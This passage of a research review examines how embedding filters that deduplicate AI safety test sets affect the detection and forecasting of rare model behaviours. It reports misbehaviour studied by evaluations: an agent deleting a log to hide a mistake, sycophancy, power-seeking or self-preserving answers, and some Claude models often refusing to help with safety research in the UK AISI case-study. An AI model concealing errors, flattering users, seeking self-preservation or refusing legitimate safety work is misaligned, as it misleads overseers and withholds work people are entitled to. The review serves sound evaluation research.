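Removing item B may be harmless if the aim is to reproduce a leaderboard, but in a safety test, a failure by only one model may be the most important result. An item that every current model passes would also seem redundant, although a future model might fail it. Response-based redundancy is therefore relative to the models already tested. Measuring it for a new test set also takes a lot of computation, because running 100 models on 2,000 items requires 200,000 responses, and more if the models' answers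 vary between attempts.

### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | What it counts | Do paraphrases inflate it? | Does it need a list of concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | Effective number of dissimilar embeddings | Yes, especially at low orders | No |
| DCScore | Items that are easy to tell apart by their embeddings | Yes, especially at low temperatures | No |
| Semantic entropy or number of groups | Groups of items that a judge considers equivalent | Only if the judge fails to match them | No, but it needs a definition of "equivalent" |
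| LLM rating of the whole set | A model's overall impression of variety | Probably, if the prompt rewards varied phrasing | No |
| Attribute Diversity | How evenly items cover named combinations | Not the number of combinations, but they can change the balance | Yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder coverage | Features that the items activate inside a model | Sometimes | No, but someone must choose the relevant features |
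| Response-based redundancy | Different patterns of results across models | Rarely | No, but it needs results from many models |

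## What does the filter do to the coverage of rare behaviours?

An embedding filter only removes items, so it cannot widen a test set's behavioural coverage. At best, it deletes repeats and leaves coverage unchanged. It can still change the share of items that elicit a rare behaviour. That share falls if those items lie closer together in embedding space than the others do, and rises if the filter mostly deletes items that elicit common behaviours.

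### Twenty triggers among 2,000 items

Suppose a developer generates 2,000 items to test an AI agent, and 20 of them can trigger a rare behaviour, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake. Each time the agent attempts one of the 20, it deletes the log with probability 0.2. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. If item i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n items is

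1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For the 20 triggers this is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. The table shows how different ways of shrinking the set would change it:

| Test set | Items | Triggers | Share of triggers | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 98.8% |
| Filter that deletes mostly triggers' neighbours | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 59.0% |
| Random half | 1,000 | About 10 | About 1% | About 88% |
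| Filter that deletes only common items | 500 | 20 | 4% | 98.8% |

The first filter deletes 80% of the triggers but only half of the other items, so deleting items at random would have worked better. The second filter keeps every trigger and cuts the cost of the test by three quarters.

The figure of 98.8% assumes that the 20 triggers give 20 independent chances to see the behaviour. If they are really one scenario in 20 wordings, whether the assumption holds depends on what the 0.2 means. It may mean that the agent is unpredictable, deleting the log in one run and leaving it alone in the next. Twenty wordings then do give 20 chances, but so would 20 runs of a single item. Or the 0.2 may express the developer's uncertainty about whether this agent has the weakness at all. In that case, either all 20 items trigger the behaviour or none does, so the chance of seeing it is 20% with one copy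 or with 20. The 98.8% was then far too high, and a filter that keeps one copy doesn't reduce coverage.

Extra runs can therefore make up for lost rewordings. After the first filter, the developer could run each of the 1,000 remaining items twice, using as many runs as the original test. The four surviving triggers would then reveal the behaviour with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83.2%. But if the filter has removed a whole scenario, such as the only item about backups, no number of runs of the remaining items will reveal whether the agent also deletes backups.

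### Why triggers may lie close together

Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a behaviour appears. A prompt that triggers a rare behaviour may therefore be nearly identical to one that doesn't, and a greedy filter will delete the triggering prompt if it reaches the other one first.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied an artificial but clear case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, under a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. This technique is meant to tie the bad behaviour to that prompt so that it doesn't appear elsewhere. The smaller models gave misaligned answers to the same unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the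 time with the malicious one. Prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

The researchers then tested what predicts how strongly a prompt triggers the behaviour. One candidate was the similarity between its BGE embedding and that of the training prompt. Another was the similarity between the hidden states (internal activity just before the model answers) that it produces and those from training. They repeated the experiment with models that had learned to answer in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlations:

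| Behaviour | Model | Text embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | −0.19 | 0.92 |

For misaligned answers, prompts with embeddings near the training prompt were usually stronger triggers, so triggers clustered to some extent and a filter would probably thin them out. For capital letters, the correlation between similarity to the training prompt and trigger strength was slightly negative, probably because the prompts included instructions not to use capitals, which resemble the training prompt in wording but have the opposite effect. A filter could easily merge such a prompt with a real trigger.

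The comparison may somewhat favour hidden states, because the researchers chose the best-performing layer of each model, while the text embedding had no comparable setting to tune. They also measured similarity to a single training prompt, whereas a filter compares items with one another. A developer with access to a model's weights could try using its hidden states to deduplicate items, but the result would apply only to that model.

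Some test designers keep nearly identical inputs on purpose. Gardner and colleagues' *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a small distance of a given input, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it answers every input correctly. This is a stricter test than average accuracy because a model that relies on a superficial cue will usually get at least one wrong.

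An embedding filter that keeps only one of two opposite claims removes the evidence that a model agrees with everyone. Suppose a sycophancy test contains 100 pairs of users who ask the assistant to agree with them. In each pair, one user makes a false claim, about vaccines for example, and the other makes the opposite, true claim. A model that agrees with everyone gets 50% of the items right but contradicts itself on every pair. The same model scores 100% if the filter keeps only the true claim from each pair, and 0% if it keeps only the false one.

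### Has anyone measured the loss?

No published study seems to have measured how many rare behaviours an embedding filter removes from a test of language models. The closest evidence comes from software testing, where developers also delete similar tests to save time.

Pan, Ghaleb and Briand (2023), in *LTM*, halved the test suites of 835 versions of 17 Java projects. They embedded the code of each test and used a search algorithm to find a half whose tests were as dissimilar as possible. With the best encoder, UniXcoder, and cosine similarity, the smaller suites had an average fault detection rate of 0.84 and saved about 42% of the running time. The average detection rate across all encoders and distance measures was 0.79.

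Whether 0.84 is good depends on how many tests detect each fault. If k tests detect a fault, a random half of a large suite will include at least one with a probability of about 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 75% for two tests and 87.5% for three. The embeddings therefore helped only if fewer than about three tests could detect a typical fault.

Results for an older method, FAST-R, suggest that selecting tests by similarity can be worse than selecting them at random. FAST-R represents tests by the terms in their code, clusters them and keeps the test at the centre of each cluster. Pan and colleagues report that its median fault detection rate on Java projects was between 0.18 and 0.22 for suites cut to between 1% and 30% of their size. A random 30% of the tests would detect at least 30% of the faults on average, provided that at least one test in the full suite detects each fault. A median isn't strictly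 comparable with an average, but FAST-R may well have done worse than chance at 30%. One possible reason is that it keeps the most typical test in each cluster and so can miss faults that only unusual tests detect.

UniXcoder's success is surprising, since at a threshold of 0.8 it found almost none of the duplicated coding problems in the study of Olmo 3's training data. But Pan and colleagues fixed the number of tests to keep instead of using a threshold, so only the relative distances mattered. Developers of synthetic test sets therefore have a reason to consider fixing the number of items too.

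These results apply only loosely to language models, because a model may misbehave on an item in one run out of five, whereas a software test normally gives the same result each time. The study also measured faults of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether the 16% that the best suites missed were the rare ones.

### What happens to the measured rate?

Filtering also changes how often a model appears to misbehave. In the example with 20 triggers, the expected rate of misbehaviour is 20 × 0.2/2,000 = 0.2% over all 2,000 items, 0.08% after the first filter, and 0.8% after the second. The same agent would therefore appear to misbehave ten times as often with the second filter as with the first.

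Weighting each remaining item by the size of its cluster, as YourBench does, can restore the original rate. If each of the four surviving triggers stands for five triggers, the weighted rate returns to 0.2%. But this works only if the items in a cluster behave alike. If the lost triggers are represented by harmless near-duplicates, the weighting counts them as harmless. For instance, if every surviving item stands for two items, the weights cancel out and the rate stays at 0.08%. Weighting also doesn't change the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, which remains 59.0%.

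It isn't obvious that the original rate is worth restoring. Suppose that a generator writes 90 versions of a scenario in which a model misbehaves 10% of the time, and 10 versions of another in which it misbehaves 60% of the time. These rates are all correct for the same model:

| How the scenarios count | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| By number of versions | 15% | How often does the model misbehave on what the generator writes? |
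| Equally | 35% | How often does it misbehave in an average scenario? |
| By real use, if the second scenario makes up 0.1% of it | 10.05% | How often will it misbehave in use? |

Cluster weights give a rate that mostly reflects what the generator tends to produce. Estimating the rate in real use requires data on real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that the industry generally selects prompts for safety tests because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. A rate measured on such a test therefore does not estimate the rate in real use, even before filtering.

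### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

A deployed model may answer billions of queries, so developers would like to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues do this by extrapolating from the items that come closest to causing a failure. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each item, for example by running it many times, and convert it into a score:

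ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of items scoring above ψ falls almost linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 1%. The value of −log p then falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third for each further factor of ten in rarity. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 4.6% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 12.9% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

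Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also had a model write 100,000 system prompts for various kinds of assistant, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the small sample had a probability above 0.5, the case where a developer would most need a forecast.

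The method assumes that the test items and the later queries come from the same distribution, which is no longer true after filtering. Suppose a filter multiplies the share of items above every high score by a constant c. The forecast for n queries then equals the unfiltered set's forecast for cn queries. In the example with 20 triggers, the first filter reduces the triggers' share from 1% to 0.4%, so c = 0.4. If this held for all high scores, the forecast of 12.9% for 100,000 queries would fall to 9.0%. With the second filter, c = 4 and the forecast would rise to 20.1%. Both changes are small compared with the method's usual error.

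A more serious error occurs if the filter removes every item of some rare kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that the model will encounter in use. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested 11 language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, in one example by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). These prompts had not been through an embedding filter, so the experiment shows how fragile the forecast is but doesn't measure how often a filter would cause the problem.

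Deduplication could also improve a forecast. If the ten highest scores all belong to rewordings of one scenario, the line describes how wording affects that scenario and may be a poor guide to others. But a developer may want to measure that effect of wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used some paraphrases of harmful requests to reliably forecast the worst result among paraphrases that it had held back. A filter that removed paraphrases would have removed the data needed for those forecasts.

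Saving money is one reason to filter a test set, but it matters less if developers can measure each item with fewer runs. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a small Qwen model showed rare harmful behaviours by sampling from a blend of that model and a less safe version of it. They report that this took 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling.

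### Bloom

Developers can also decide how much repetition they want before generating any items. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that works this way. A language model takes a description of a behaviour and writes scenarios that might elicit it. Another model plays the user and any software tools as it runs each scenario with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

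A diversity setting controls how many scenarios the first model writes from scratch. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten base scenarios and four altered versions of each. To check the setting, Gupta and colleagues generated six sets of 50 conversations, each at a different diversity setting. The behaviour was delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs. Another model, the meta-judge, rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 10 without knowing the setting, and its ratings matched the settings closely.

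This check is better than most because the researchers knew how many base scenarios each set contained. But a set that repeats ten scenarios five times is fairly easy to spot. The result doesn't show that 50 base scenarios test 50 different things, or that the meta-judge would detect it if they didn't.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how stable the scores were by running each of 50 scenarios five times, then doing a similar test with five versions of each of ten base scenarios. In both tests, scenarios with a very high or very low average score gave consistent results, while those with middling averages varied a lot. This is partly arithmetic, since five scores can average 1 only if they are all 1, whereas an average of about 5 can come from five similar scores or from a mixture of 1s and 10s. Because both tests showed the same pattern, much of the variation between versions may be randomness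 between runs. To isolate the effect of wording, a developer would have to subtract the variance between repeated runs from the variance between versions.

Repeated versions of a scenario are most valuable when the scenario brings out the behaviour only some of the time. If it does so half the time, five versions run once each would all miss the behaviour with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a filter deletes four of them and the developer runs the remaining one once, the chance of missing it rises to 50%. For a scenario that always or never brings out the behaviour, deleting the other versions makes no difference. An embedding filter treats both kinds of scenario the same way because it doesn't use the scores.

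Coverage depends on the model that acts out the scenarios as well as on the items. When four models acted out the same scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one of the quirks the researchers had planted, a tendency to become more and more upbeat. The model with the quirk scored on average only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points higher when other models acted out the scenarios.

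### Even topics, uneven questions

The Bloom researchers also examined what kinds of scenario different models write. They asked for 100 political questions to test a model for bias, and had another model classify each by topic, type of question and political charge. The topics were spread fairly evenly whichever model wrote the questions. The other two features were not:

- Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 strongly favoured questions that ask for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 strongly favoured questions about policy.
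- Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant.
- GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions.

Changes to the instructions had similar effects. Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the output more charged in both directions. When Claude could search the web and the prompt suggested the two main US parties' websites for inspiration, its questions became mostly neutral and about policy. The effect of reasoning effort is less clear. Switching off extended thinking produced an almost perfect political balance according to the appendix, but reasoning had no meaningful effect on the distribution according to the main text.

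This evidence is the most direct in the section because it concerns real test items. A developer who looked only at topics would have judged the four models' sets about equally diverse. Yet GPT-5's set would contain few items that could reveal a model that stays neutral when asked about tax policy but takes sides when someone angrily asks for its opinion. Embeddings respond strongly to topic and weakly to stance, so an embedding score would probably miss the difference too. None of the configurations produced many questions about culture, and a filter cannot add items that the generator never wrote.

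### Filtering inside a grid

One way to protect rare items is to decide in advance which situations the test must cover and compare items only within each situation. A greedy filter always keeps the first item it processes, so it can't remove every item from any situation.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built such a grid at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Each scenario combines one setting from each of four factors:

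| Factor | What varies |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | The aim of the work, such as reducing self-preservation in a model or improving its mathematics |
| Research activity | The task, such as generating training data or summarising experiments |
| Replacement threat | Whether the work will change the model under test or a different model |
| Autonomy | Whether the model works alone or with a user |

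The researchers tested four models, and none of them sabotaged the research in any scenario. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. The researchers changed one factor at a time and traced most of the refusals to the motivation for the research.

This comparison relies on pairs of nearly identical scenarios. When two scenarios differ only in the replacement threat, their text may differ mainly in the name of the model that the research will change. An embedding filter applied to the whole set would probably merge them, and the developer could no longer tell whether the threat made a difference. Filtering separately within each combination of settings avoids this.

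Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, go further by varying the underlying decision before choosing a setting. SIGMA produces training data instead of tests, but the first steps would suit either. It uses 12 domains, such as medicine and education, and three sources of danger: a malicious user, a malicious environment and a misaligned model. Together these make 36 cells. Scenarios are then generated as follows:

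1. For each source of danger, a language model lists behavioural contrasts. Each states in at most a dozen words what an honest actor would do and what a dishonest one would do instead, without any setting.
2. A program assigns each contrast to one domain.
3. The model turns the contrast into a scenario in that domain.
4. A separate call to the model compares the scenario with those already accepted in the same cell, and rejects it if it seems to repeat one.
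5. A program removes exact duplicates within the cell.

Under the instructions for the first step, two contrasts count as the same if one sentence could state both. This rule is much closer to a measure of conceptual diversity than a cosine threshold is, because changing the setting from a hospital to a warehouse doesn't create a new contrast. The process yielded 935 scenarios, an average of 26 per cell. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the process doesn't guarantee that all the scenarios differ in meaning.

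SIGMA then turns each scenario into pairs of tasks that differ in one key fact, such as whether the agent has authorisation, so that the right response changes. Each pair is a contrast set of two tasks, and an embedding filter would probably delete one task from many of the pairs.

The results suggest that SIGMA's data is useful but don't isolate the effect of the contrasts. Training on it reduced the rate of unethical actions in one benchmark from 79.1% to 3.8%. A version of an existing method that used prompts from the same 36 cells without the contrasts reached 11.6%, but it also differed in several other ways. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of task pairs they developed from each scenario. The rate was 9.8% with one pair per scenario, 1.1% with two and 3.8% with eight, so variations beyond the second added little. Extra variations might be more useful in a test, where they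 also make the estimates more precise.

### Merging only items that behave alike

A developer can also require evidence from behaviour before merging two items. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies such a rule to shortcuts that text classifiers learn, such as treating any sentence containing "never" as a contradiction. A language model proposes patterns, each with a description and a line of code that finds the matching examples. *UNMASK* merges two patterns only if their embeddings are similar and they match many of the same examples. It measures the overlap between example sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

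On a dataset of sentence pairs, this step reduced 301 patterns to 172. But an earlier step had already cut 625 patterns to 395 using only exact matches and how similar the descriptions were, so it may have removed some distinct patterns before the safer rule applied. The safer rule also misses some duplicates. On a set of film reviews, it kept two patterns for negative adjectives that matched exactly the same validation examples, because their descriptions were not similar enough.

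For a test set, A and B could be the sets of models that misbehave on each item. This rule can keep two sycophancy items with opposite stances, as the response-based methods described earlier can. But those methods would merge an algebra question with a history question just because the same models fail both, and this rule would not.

Rare behaviours make the rule harder to apply. If each model misbehaves with probability 0.2 on two equivalent items, and the developer runs each item once, the expected overlap is about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, so the rule would keep both items. If the developer runs each item 20 times and counts a model as failing when it misbehaves at least once, the overlap rises to about 0.98. When no model misbehaves on either item, both sets of failing models are empty and the overlap is undefined, so the developer would need another way to find duplicates.

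When a filter has to choose between similar items, it can favour the rare ones. *FairDeDup* (2024) does this for images. The developer describes concepts that matter, such as particular groups of people, and the filter keeps the image in each cluster that is most similar to the concepts poorly represented so far. A test developer could do the same with behaviours. The filter would still rely on embeddings to recognise them, so it would work better for an unusual topic than for a subtle change in what the user asks.

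### What a grid leaves out

All of these methods except the behavioural merging rule depend on a list of situations or concepts, and a list covers only what its author thought of. Souly and colleagues say they tested only a limited set of scenarios, and a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection or after some other trigger. A grid that doesn't vary the chance of detection would not reveal sabotage that depends on that confidence, however many items it contained.

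In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) make a similar point about safety testing in general, which is that teams inside AI companies tend to test for harms that developers have defined, and these may differ from the harms users would name. Their benchmark covers 37 behaviours with 904 scenarios. To avoid relying on one source, they combined scenarios from Bloom, scenarios from Petri, a tool that explores a model's behaviour more freely, and scenarios that people wrote from documented incidents. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios. Sparse autoencoders might also suggest missing concepts.

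The simplest way to find out what a filter has removed is to run each deleted item once before discarding it. In the example with 20 triggers, the first filter deletes 16, and a single run of each would reveal the behaviour with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97.2%. This check takes 1,000 extra runs, so the filter saves no runs on the first model tested. But the developer could then restore the items that mattered and use the smaller set for later models, repeating the check occasionally in case a new model fails on items that earlier ones passed.
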